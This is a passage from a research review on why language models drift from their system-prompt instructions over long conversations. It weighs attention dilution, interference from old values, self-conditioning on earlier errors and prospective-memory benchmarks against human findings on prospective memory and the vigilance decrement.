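where D is the distance, and each frequency θ_b has its own weight w_b and shift ψ_b. This is a sum of waves, so the score can rise as well as fall when text moves further back. A memory that decays only gets weaker.

In models such as Kimi K3, older text fades from the running state. This is more like decay than interference, but it depends on how many tokens the model has processed rather than how much time has passed.

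The best evidence that distance alone does harm comes from Du and colleagues, who blocked models from attending to the filler between some facts and a question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 blocked tokens. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes the usual interpretation of this result. Liu had a small Qwen model retrieve a four-digit code from 32,000 tokens of neutral text, such as random words. The model was right 96–99% of the time when it could attend to the filler and 48–54% when it could not. Blocking the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which the model would not have seen in training, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of distance in an ordinary conversation.

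Added length sometimes lowered scores in Liu's tests. On general-knowledge questions, about 4,000 tokens of visible blank space lowered the same model's score from 59% to 36%, while neutral text of that length lowered it by less than two points.

### The prompt's share of attention

Attention weights add up to one, so a system prompt can lose weight simply because other text arrives. Suppose the prompt has S tokens and the rest of the context has N. If each prompt token's attention score is higher than every other token's by d, the prompt's share of the attention is

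S·e^d / (S·e^d + N)

The table shows this share for a prompt of 200 tokens.

| Other tokens | No advantage (d = 0) | Advantage of ln 100 (d ≈ 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

In psychological terms, the decline down each column is a form of interference, though it looks like decay. The prompt's own contribution, S·e^d, is the same in every row of a column, and only the amount of competing text changes. Deleting that text would immediately restore the prompt's share, whereas a decayed memory would stay weak.

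The formula gives all the other tokens the same score, but some compete much more strongly than others. When the prompt has an advantage of ln 100 over 20,000 other tokens, its share is 50%. Adding 200 ordinary tokens would lower that share to 49.8%, while adding 200 tokens that score as highly as the prompt would lower it to 33%.

In Liu's retrieval experiment, accuracy fell to 11–21% in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the neutral filler was replaced with statements like "The secret code of the river is 4821", some of which gave a different code for the same river. Across five small models, the attention left on the correct statement accounted for 35–58% of the variation in the drop in accuracy, and text length accounted for 2–8%. In one model, the drop stayed near zero until the correct statement's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If the same is true of rules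 in a system prompt, a gradual loss of attention could produce a sudden change in behaviour. But Liu did not manipulate attention in these tests, so the correlation does not prove that lost attention caused the errors.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured a prompt's influence inside the model more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then compared its internal states at later points in that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55–0.7 in trained models. With α at 0.6, the difference at 1,024 tokens would be about 8% of its size at 16 tokens. If the model attended equally to every token and the prompt's influence matched its share of attention, α would be 1 and the difference would shrink faster.

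The prompts in these comparisons differed, for example, in a single word, the phrasing or the language. The comparisons do not show whether a rule keeps its influence longer than a descriptive detail does.

### Li and colleagues' attention measurements

Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that one attention head gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen steadily with every token, including those in the model's own replies.

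One proposed explanation is that the model's own words resemble the text already in its context, while the other speaker's messages bring in unfamiliar material. Because this explanation depends on the content of the messages, it fits interference better than a steady effect of distance. But the explanation comes from a simplified mathematical model, and the measurement covers one attention head out of about a thousand, in a smaller model than the one used to measure drift.

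Li and colleagues warn that their observation shows "merely the co-occurrence" of falling attention and drift. To go further, they changed the attention directly, with a method called split-softmax. If the prompt's share is π, the method raises it to

π′ = π^k

with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompt better, at some cost to its score on a general-knowledge test.

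More attention to the system prompt can improve adherence even if something else caused the drift, so the improvement does not show that lost attention was the cause. If fading attention were the main cause, one would expect the extra attention to help most late in the conversation. Yet split-softmax, which increases attention to the system prompt, worked better than repeating the prompt in the early rounds and worse in the later ones.

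Xiang's results raise the same doubt. Boosting models' attention to the instruction improved adherence but also made them echo its wording. In multi-turn conversations, a boost that grew with context length did no better than a constant boost of the same average size.

A prompt's share of attention also can't be the only factor. Earlier replies that follow a rule reduce that share, as other text does, but in experiments by Robinette and colleagues they made models follow the rule more often.

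### Old values that compete with new ones

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a standard test of proactive interference to language models. The model reads a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock", then "tools: plunger", then "visual art: Basquiat". It must then give the latest value in each category. The answer is always the last entry for its category, so it is easy to locate, but the earlier entries compete with it.

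As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling. At first, most errors were earlier values from the right category. People also suffer from interference on similar tasks, but their accuracy levels off.

More updates also make the text longer. To control for this, Wang and Sun kept the whole stream the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories but less than 5% right with all 46. Length can't explain that drop, so something else must matter. But the control doesn't show that the cause is competition from old values, because the number of old values also stayed the same while the model had to track and write down more.

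Guo and colleagues provide a better control by comparing streams of equal length with and without repeated updates to the same item. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect without the updates and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right item. The correct value was usually still detectable inside the model, but the model did not use it, much as a model can restate a rule and then break it. In a related test with dialogues, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state gave the current value an average probability of 85% even when the model had answered with an old one.

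Newer models can handle far more updates. GPT-5 and Gemini gave 36 correct answers out of 36 with 256 old values in the text. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases when it had to work out the current state from a log of 2,048 operations, but in all 40 when the text stated the current state. Each operation in those logs depended on earlier ones, so some failures may be errors of reasoning rather than interference.

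#### Interference with the first value

These studies test whether old text disrupts the use of new text, but a standing instruction is old text that models must keep following as new text arrives. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested both directions with the same streams of updates, asking 39 models for either the first or the latest value in each category. Every model recalled the first values more accurately than the latest. With 50 values per category, models recalled the first one 96% of the time on average. With 300, they were right about 25% of the time for the first value and 3% for the latest. People, by contrast, usually lose old associations more readily than new ones.

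The advantage of the first value ranged from very large for OpenAI's o1 to almost absent for Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that models drift because they cannot retrieve an early instruction. The algebra tutor's conversation does not contain hundreds of competing rules, and drift can appear within eight rounds. However, Chattaraj and Raj explicitly asked for the first value, while a student who sends an equation is not asking for the tutor's rule.

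### Errors that lead to more errors

In most conversations, the text that competes with a rule is more likely to be the model's own replies, particularly those that broke the rule, than another rule. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a model's earlier errors. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the task went on.

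To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and tested the models at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text in the most likely way, which makes another mistake likely after a text full of them.

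Self-conditioning could produce drift without any loss of attention to the rule. Suppose a tutor has a 2% chance of giving away the answer in each round until its first lapse, and gives it away every round after that. Among many such tutors, adherence would be 98% in round 1 and 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, in round 30. Average adherence would fall steadily even though neither distance nor length affects any of the tutors. Real models do not copy their lapses so completely, but even partial copying would make adherence fall over time.

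The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. A model can work out the correct answer to an arithmetic problem afresh on each turn, so reasoning may offer less protection when the task is to keep to a style or withhold an answer.

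### An experiment to separate the causes

The evidence favours interference in a broad sense, because the content of the intervening text has usually mattered more than its length. Neutral filler did little harm in Liu's retrieval task, and Ding and colleagues found that real coding sessions changed a model's default character more than filler of the same length. Models in SEQUOR followed a newly stated rule well even late in a conversation. A model followed its system prompt more often when Liu, Jang and colleagues replaced its earlier concessions to the user with replies that had not given in.

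Competition for attention and imitation of earlier replies are different kinds of interference, and most studies can't separate their effects. Distance may also contribute, since one of the models Robinette and colleagues tested did worse in longer conversations even when most earlier replies had followed the rule.

An experiment could separate decay from interference by putting one rule in the system prompt and varying the text between the rule and a forked probe, while keeping the number of tokens the same. The table shows how adherence should compare with adherence in a short conversation if only decay or only interference caused the forgetting.

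| Text after the rule | Distance alone | Competition for attention | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Lower | About the same | About the same |
| Replies that keep the rule | Lower | Lower | The same or higher |
| Replies that break the rule | Lower | Lower | Much lower |

The replies that keep the rule and the replies that break it should cover the same topics and receive about the same amount of attention, which researchers can measure in open-weight models. Researchers could then raise the prompt's share of attention back to its level in the short conversation. If adherence recovered fully, lost attention would be enough to explain the drift. If models still copied the replies that broke the rule, imitation would have a separate effect.

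Robinette and colleagues compared replies that keep a rule with replies that break it. Their results mostly fit imitation as the explanation, but the comparison had no neutral filler of equal length. Running the full experiment on current models, with and without reasoning, would also show whether the protection Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic extends to standing instructions.

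## Instructions to be carried out later or on a condition

When a rule applies to every reply, each reply that follows it gives the model an example to imitate. An instruction to be carried out later or on a condition has no such examples before it is first needed. Suppose a teacher adds this to the algebra tutor's system prompt: "If a student mentions an exam, tell them about the revision sheet." If the student first mentions an exam in round 30, the context holds 29 replies in which the instruction correctly had no effect and none that shows how to follow it.

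Psychologists call the human equivalent *prospective memory*, which means remembering to carry out an intention at a set time or when a set event occurs. The *prospective component* is noticing at the right moment that there is something to do, and it fails when someone walks past the pharmacy without thinking of their prescription. The *retrospective component* is remembering what there is to do, as when someone goes into the pharmacy and has to recall what to ask for.

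An intention can be *event-based* or *time-based*. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* describes experiments by McFarland and Glisky in which people answered trivia questions on a computer. In the event-based task, they also had to press a key whenever the word "state" appeared. In the time-based task, they had to respond every five minutes, with a clock icon on the screen. *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* reports that people usually do worse on time-based tasks, but the participants in that study, who did simulated household chores, did worse on event-based ones.

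A chat model can follow a time-based instruction, such as suggesting a break after 40 minutes, only if software gives it the time. It also can't send a message between the user's messages unless a program calls it.

### The standard laboratory task

Einstein and McDaniel introduced the usual laboratory task in 1990. People do an absorbing *ongoing task* and have to interrupt it when a cue appears. In a common version, they judge whether strings of letters are real words and press a different key if they see the name of an animal, such as "tiger". Nobody reminds them of the animals once the task begins.

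A delay normally separates the instruction from the ongoing task, so that people stop thinking about the intention. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* counts a task without such a delay as a test of vigilance, because people can keep watching for the cue.

The two main theories disagree about whether people must always watch for it. The *preparatory attentional and memory processes* theory holds that they must, and that this takes attention away from the ongoing task. Having an intention should therefore always carry a cost, which researchers usually measure as a slowing:

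cost = response time with the intention − response time without it

McDaniel and Einstein's *multiprocess* theory holds that people sometimes monitor for the cue and sometimes the cue alone brings the intention to mind. Monitoring is necessary for time-based intentions and for cues that are easy to miss. A conspicuous cue, or one closely linked to the intended action, can work without monitoring. The theory therefore predicts that holding an intention will impair performance on some tasks and have little or no effect on others.

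Experiments have found evidence of both monitoring for cues and spontaneous retrieval. *Loads and loads and loads* cites studies in which adding an intention slowed the ongoing task, including one in which people who slowed down more also responded to more cues. It also cites studies that found no slowing, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts slowing every time. But spontaneous retrieval may still need some attention. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* reports that Harrison and colleagues encouraged people to rely on spontaneous retrieval and then gave them a second task. A moderately demanding task did not impair their prospective memory, but having to generate random numbers did.

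Slowing is also only an indirect sign of monitoring, as Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022) point out in *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory*. They tracked people's eye movements to measure monitoring more directly.

### Two patients who knew what to do but did not start

A person can lose much of the prospective component and keep the retrospective one. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* (Carlesimo, di Paola and colleagues, 2014) describes two young men whose head injuries had damaged the front of the frontal lobes. G.P. was 18 and had been injured in a road accident a year earlier. V.B. was 24 and had been injured at seven. Both had trouble keeping appointments. V.B. began a therapy programme for this problem, but it ended early because he had so much difficulty keeping to the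 schedule.

In the time-based test, the examiner asked each man to do four simple things after 15 minutes, such as switching on the light and signing the date on a sheet of paper. Until then he worked on written exercises, with a clock on the wall to one side. If he had done nothing two minutes after the time was up, the examiner asked whether he remembered that he was supposed to do something. Each man took the test four times, with different things to do each time.

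In the event-based test, the men read sequences of four words and repeated them forwards or backwards. They also had to press a key whenever a target word appeared, which it did 16 times. The table compares them with healthy people of similar age and education.

| | G.P. | G.P.'s controls | V.B. | V.B.'s controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions started on time, out of 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
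| Actions done or recalled correctly, out of 16 | 15 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Appearances of target words signalled, out of 16 | 6 | 12.1 | 6 | 11.6 |
| Target words recalled afterwards, out of 10 | 4 | 7.1 | 8 | 6.6 |

G.P. did 15 of the 16 actions once the examiner prompted him. V.B.'s 13.5 includes some actions he remembered without a prompt. V.B. also recalled more target words than his controls did, so forgetting the words can't explain why he missed most of their appearances. G.P. had a poorer memory for words, which may have contributed to his misses in the event-based test.

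Carlesimo and colleagues examined whether such failures come from a more general problem with planning, attention or switching between tasks. G.P. was slow on several tests of these abilities, but V.B. scored in the normal range on all of them. A person can therefore fail to start intended actions even when standard tests detect no general impairment. But V.B. also had trouble holding back inappropriate responses, so the tests may have missed one.

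Two patients can't show which part of the brain matters, particularly when their damage is extensive. In *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues (2011) compared 45 people with damage in different parts of the brain. Damage at the very front of the right frontal lobe was associated specifically with failures on time-based tasks.

The examiner's question worked much like the recall probes that researchers use with chat models. The men learned from it that there was something to do, and they could then say what it was. Similarly, a model may break a rule and then restate it when asked.

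### Mittal's experiments with formatting rules

In March 2026, Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* applied the idea of prospective memory to language models. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public test whose rules a program can check. Six prompts tested each of 15 kinds of rule, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas, using exactly three bullet points or ending with a given phrase. Most prompts also set a small writing task. Mittal added a second task after the words "Additionally, please also complete the following" and measured how much adherence fell. Including the reminder conditions, the study covered over 8,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the rule.

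| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| News article to summarise | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Mittal's abstract gives the drops as 2–21%, but in these figures they range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. The drops don't rise steadily with the amount of work, since DeepSeek and Llama did better with three maths problems than with one.

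Adherence fell much more for some rules than for others. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek's adherence to rules about the closing phrase fell by 50 points, as did Llama's adherence to rules requiring JSON, a data format. Adherence to bans on commas or particular words barely fell. Mittal suggests that the model can apply a ban at every token, whereas it must act on a closing-phrase rule later, and the rule has lost influence by the time the model reaches the end of its response.

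The rules also seemed to harm performance on the main task. On single maths problems, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3% without a rule to 85.9% with one, and the other two models lost 3 and 11 points. Mittal highlights a larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule, so it mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of the extra problems. The 27% is also odd because o4-mini scored 54% with five problems.

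#### Forgetting or a question of scope

Mittal examined 187 replies in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule that it had followed without that task. In 169 of them, the failure was of a kind in which the model typically follows the rule in one part of the reply but not in another. For example, one prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it. It had evidently retained the rule but applied it only to the song, which is a reasonable reading of the prompt. The reply failed because the program checked the end of the whole reply.

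This problem of scope could explain why models followed rules about the ending so poorly. A closing phrase is no longer at the end once the model has answered another question below it. But in a separate experiment with several rules at once, DeepSeek and Llama added a required postscript, which also comes at the end, in at least 98% of cases.

The experiments also add load but very little delay. The rule is in the same message as the tasks, which would make this closer to a vigilance test by the definition in *Transparent Meta-Analysis*. Adding one maths problem hardly changed the wait within the reply, as replies averaged 538 tokens without it and 624 with it.

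The figures for individual rules are imprecise because Mittal used only six prompts of each kind and repeated them in all three runs. A single prompt that fails every time lowers the score by 17 points, which is how much o4-mini and Llama lost on the closing phrase. Mittal acknowledges that only the overall pattern is reliable.

Models may also keep following bans on particular words because ordinary replies rarely contain those words. But this doesn't explain why they follow a ban on commas, which most replies would otherwise contain, so Mittal's explanation may be right for that ban.

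#### What the reminder changed

Mittal reports that a reminder brought adherence back to 90–100%. But the prompts with the reminder also put the rule first, under a heading in capitals, and left out the original writing task, so the model had one task instead of two. With one maths problem, the average reply was about half as long as before.

The experiment with several rules gives a better estimate of the closing reminder's effect, because it used the same prompts with and without the reminder. The reminder raised adherence by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, though adherence fell in some conditions. So most of the recovery in the main experiment probably came from the other changes to the prompt.

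### Triggers that arrive many turns later

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a delay between an intention and the cue to act on it. In one scenario, a user mentions early on that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. Many turns later, after discussing other things, the user writes "I've arrived," and the model should remind them about the cello.

In the main version, nobody has asked for a reminder, so a model that doesn't give one shows a lack of initiative rather than a failure to follow an instruction. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with an explicit request added to the early message, such as asking for "a heads-up" if the user seems to have forgotten, but without revealing what the trigger would be. The table shows how often the model gave the right reminder in conversations of about 2,500 tokens and in versions lengthened to about 40,000 with other dialogue.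 In half of the tests, the message with the trigger also contained an unrelated request, such as one for a restaurant recommendation.

| What the model had to watch for | Trigger alone, short | Trigger alone, long | With another request, short | With another request, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risk from something left behind or unfinished | 100.0% | 80.6% | 60.2% | 40.7% |
| A deadline | 81.1% | 58.0% | 51.0% | 32.9% |
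| A breach of the user's own rule | 99.2% | 98.5% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| A chance to resume an interrupted task | 98.2% | 89.3% | 73.2% | 23.2% |

GPT-4.1 was given the same request in short and long conversations, and it carried the request out less often after a longer delay, even though the request was still in the context. This is good evidence of drift from conditional instructions, but GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones may do better. StateTrack-Bench also includes conditional rules, but its main test ends after 12 turns.

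The model did best when the trigger resembled the instruction. For example, a user's rule might forbid takeout orders over $50, and a later request for an expensive order would contain some of the same words. In the other three groups, at least 94% of the triggers shared no content words with the original message. This pattern fits the multiprocess theory's claim that a cue closely linked to an intention can bring it to mind. But the groups also differ in other ways, and a similarity to human results doesn't mean that the model retrieves intentions as people do.

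#### Recall, false alarms and load

In the version without an explicit request, Zhang and colleagues tested both whether GPT-4o could recall the information and whether it acted on it. GPT-4o correctly answered at least 98% of questions such as where the cello was, even in contexts of 100,000 tokens. Its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest contexts to under 40% in the longest. The results resemble those of G.P. and V.B., but the examiner had told the two men to act. Nobody had asked GPT-4o for a reminder, so it may have had the information without taking a reminder to be part of its task.

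Counting only successful reminders would favour a model that always gives one. In other scenarios, the user had already dealt with the problem, so the model should not have given a reminder. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning level, gave 98% of the needed reminders when the trigger came alone, but withheld a reminder in only 44% of the cases where none was needed. GPT-4o gave 63% of the needed reminders and withheld unneeded ones in 83% of cases.

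Zhang and colleagues also had a Qwen3 reasoning model solve a competition maths problem between the early message and the trigger, and kept its full reasoning in the context. The model gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and 40% after around 50,000. Among problems with 30,000–50,000 tokens of reasoning, it gave the right reminder more often after a correct solution (47.1% of 272 cases) than after a wrong one (37.8% of 143). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a hard problem uses up capacity that the model needs for the reminder. They call the difference statistically robust, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Another possible explanation is that a failed solution is more distracting to reread.

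### Agents with a week of errands

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested AI agents on a simulated week based on Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory. At each of 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, chooses what to do next and decides whether any of its errands is due. There are 81 errands to carry out, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear in the scene, while the agent can find others only by checking the clock, its email or another source. The score combines correct actions (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed errands (FN):

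Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Eight models averaged 60.0% in the basic setup and 65.1% in the best one, which let the agent switch on periodic prompts to check for cues. Liu and Gabriel attribute the 65.1% to GPT-5.4 in their abstract, but that model scored 79.1%.

Agents carried out only 45% of the errands they had learned about on an earlier day, and 50% with the optional prompts. Each model had only seven such errands, so the difference is three errands out of 56. The agents did worst when the cue was hidden in a source other than the clock. No single-agent setup caught more than 16% of these cues.

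More frequent checking helped agents notice cues but also made them act when nothing was due. Automatic prompts every 30 simulated minutes raised the success rate for errands that depended on the clock from 46% to 60%. They also raised the number of false alarms across the eight models from 199 to 489. The benchmark can't show whether monitoring makes agents worse at their ongoing activities, an effect that psychologists measure, because its scoring ignores how well agents choose those activities.

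PM-Bench also gives agents more help than people usually get. Every step includes a menu of possible actions that mixes errands due now with later ones and distractors. An agent that sees "Take antibiotic at breakfast" on the menu doesn't have to recall the errand, only recognise that it is breakfast time. The low scores therefore reflect problems with timing and checking more than problems with remembering what to do.

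#### Keeping intentions outside the model

V.B. managed his university course with a diary and a tablet, and agents can use something similar. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) keep a list of intentions, each stored with a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Ordinary code updates the list and checks set times, and the model judges whether other triggers have occurred. This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score on PM-Bench from 67.7% to 82.9%. The model missed four of the seven errands from earlier days without the list and none with it. Six conventional memory systems, which store notes about the past and look up relevant ones, all lowered its score.

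*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that separates remembering an intention from deciding when to act on it. If a user asks an agent to share slides after they are approved, a message about revisions is relevant but is not a reason to share them yet. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 70% of the errands in PM-Bench, compared with 43% without a memory system. Its false alarms fell from 22.5 to 10 per 100 steps.

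These gains don't show that the agents had forgotten their errands, because Zhao and Wu's agent already had access to the earlier dialogue when it scored 67.7%. Their system restates the pending errands at every step, rules out those that can't be due and prompts the agent to check hidden sources. Adding these aids one at a time could show whether the agent mainly needed help remembering the errand, recognising when to act or looking for the cue.

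## Why people's attention to a task declines over time

A person on a long monitoring task must stay ready for something that rarely happens, much as an agent must keep checking whether an errand is due. As time passes, people usually miss more of these rare signals or respond to them more slowly, although they still know what they are looking for. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. It resembles instruction drift more closely in timing than the goal neglect in Duncan's experiments does, because people start well and then decline.

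In 1943 the British authorities asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Observers watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

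Later studies mostly found the same early drop, but it describes group averages better than individuals, whose performance rarely follows a smooth curve. The psychologist Hancock argues that the decline is largely a product of the laboratory, where people have to watch for something that doesn't matter to them. In one study, people reading mammograms, where a miss could be serious, did not get worse at detecting cancers. But drivers supervising automated cars do get worse at noticing critical events, even in realistic conditions.

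### Poorer discrimination or greater caution

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or simply more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. The measure of discrimination is d′, or z(H) − z(F), as in the study of corrections by Basta and colleagues. Here H is the share of signals that the observer reports, and F is the share of other events that the observer mistakes for signals. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, also give the formula for the *criterion*, c, which measures caution:

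c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher value means that the observer needs stronger evidence before responding.

Suppose an observer's hits fall from 80% to 60% during a watch, while false alarms fall from 10% to 5%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| End of the watch | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

The observer's discrimination has declined only slightly, but their caution has risen a great deal. The change in criterion alone would have lowered hits to 64%, while the change in d′ alone would have lowered them to 77% and raised false alarms to 12%. A researcher who counted only hits could mistake this observer's caution for an inability to see the signals.

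Thomson and colleagues attribute most of the vigilance decrement to growing caution, a shift in the criterion for reporting a signal, but others dispute this. McCarley and Yamani varied signal strength so they could also count lapses, which are errors on signals that should be too clear to miss. They found that discrimination, caution and lapses all changed, and caution changed most. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same approach found reliable changes only in caution and lapses. Some of the decline may therefore be a reasonable adjustment as people learn during the watch that signals are rare.

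### Exhaustion and boredom

According to *resource depletion* theories, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which only rest can restore. The best evidence is that the decline is often steeper when the task is harder, for example when signals are faint, and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. People also tend to report stress and fatigue afterwards.

The main difficulty is that it is unclear what the supply consists of. One proposal is glucose, with a reserve stored in cells that support neurons, but some studies have found that low blood sugar does not impair sustained attention. People can also recover without resting. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance declined over two hours and then recovered when the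 researchers offered an incentive.

*Underload* theories instead hold that watching for rare events is dull, so attention drifts from the task, often to the person's own thoughts. Consistent with this, people report more off-task thoughts as a task goes on, and they often do better when the task is more varied or engaging. But these theories don't easily explain why harder tasks can make the decline steeper. One study found a decline with low and high demands but not with intermediate ones. This would reconcile the two accounts, but the result does not always replicate.

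Several causes can reduce attention at once, as Rann and Almor (2025) point out in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. Across two experiments, 123 people tracked a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to signals. The decline should be clearest with fast signals if the cause is depletion, and with slow signals if it is underload. If people are shifting effort between the tasks, one should improve as the other gets worse. Different measures declined at different times, and Rann and Almor concluded that a combination of theories fitted best.

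### The cost of staying on task

According to the *opportunity-cost* theory, people have a fixed capacity for demanding mental work that does not run out with use. They keep weighing the current task against other uses of that capacity, such as planning the weekend, and their attention shifts when the alternatives seem more valuable.

Esterman and colleagues tested this with monetary stakes. Photographs of cities and mountains faded into one another every 0.8 seconds, and participants had to press a button for each city but not for the rare mountains. In both versions of the task, they began with $18 at stake. In one, each mistaken press for a mountain cost 25 cents, so the amount still at risk shrank over time. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for one specially marked mountain. They were told that this mountain could appear at any time, but it always appeared after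 ten minutes, and the researchers analysed only the period before it.

When participants did the small-loss version first, their d′ fell by 0.08 per minute. It did not decline significantly when they then did the large-loss version. Depletion theories don't predict this, because the large-loss version was just as demanding and the participants had already worked through one session.

The order mattered. A second group did the large-loss version first and declined by about 0.1 per minute, much as people do without any reward. In a third experiment, people did the large-loss version twice and did not decline significantly either time. Practice alone can't explain the benefit, because the second group still declined when they did the small-loss version after ten minutes of practice. The most consistent result is that a constant large stake helps people who already know the task. Each group had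 only about 18 people, so the conflicting results for beginners may be due to chance.

#### What feedback changed

Robison and colleagues compared the depletion theory with all theories in which people divide a constant capacity between the task and other things. If attention depends on a supply that runs out, telling people their scores might lead them to use more of it and do better throughout, but their performance should still decline at the same rate. If people divide a constant capacity, feedback could also make the decline less steep.

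In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash for 40 milliseconds and pressed a key only for a zero, not for a D or a reversed D. The task lasted nine minutes, with a ten-second break after each block of 90 trials. During the breaks, half the students saw their accuracy for the block, and the others saw only a countdown. Between the first and last blocks, d′ fell by 0.60 standard deviations for students without feedback and hardly changed for those with it.

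Part of this difference arose because students with feedback improved after the first block. From the second block onwards they also declined, by 0.27 standard deviations compared with 0.50 for students without feedback. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, d′ fell by 0.40 with feedback and 1.09 without it. Feedback reduced the decline in both experiments, but the longer one shows that some decline remained.

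In a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, Robison and colleagues found no effect of feedback on the level of performance or its decline. They then looked at scores on reasoning tests and found that feedback had helped lower scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. They had not planned this analysis, and the universities may differ in other ways. Self-rated motivation fell equally with and without feedback, so these ratings are no evidence that feedback works by motivating people.

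The first two experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the depletion explanation. A defender could still argue that performance suffers only when people commit less than some minimum amount of attention, and that feedback keeps them above that minimum for longer.

### Habituation to the goal

People's attention might also decline because they habituate to a goal they hold constantly in mind, much as they stop noticing a steady hum. Ariga and Lleras, who proposed this in 2011, found that performance on a long monitoring task declined in people who worked on it continuously, but not in people who briefly switched to another task twice. The switches were too short to provide much rest, so the researchers suggested that returning to the task made its goal active again.

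However, breaks don't reliably help. The students without feedback in Robison's experiments had a ten-second break about every minute and a half, and their attention still declined. The countdown during these breaks may not have displaced the goal as a second task would. Robison and colleagues suggest that their feedback may have worked partly by reactivating the goal, which would fit this theory, but they did not test this directly.

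### Weakening control over attention

Thomson and colleagues' *resource-control* theory combines parts of the other accounts. In this theory, a person's attentional capacity stays constant and mind-wandering is the default. Keeping attention on a task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal. This control weakens during the task, so unrelated thoughts take up more of the capacity over time.

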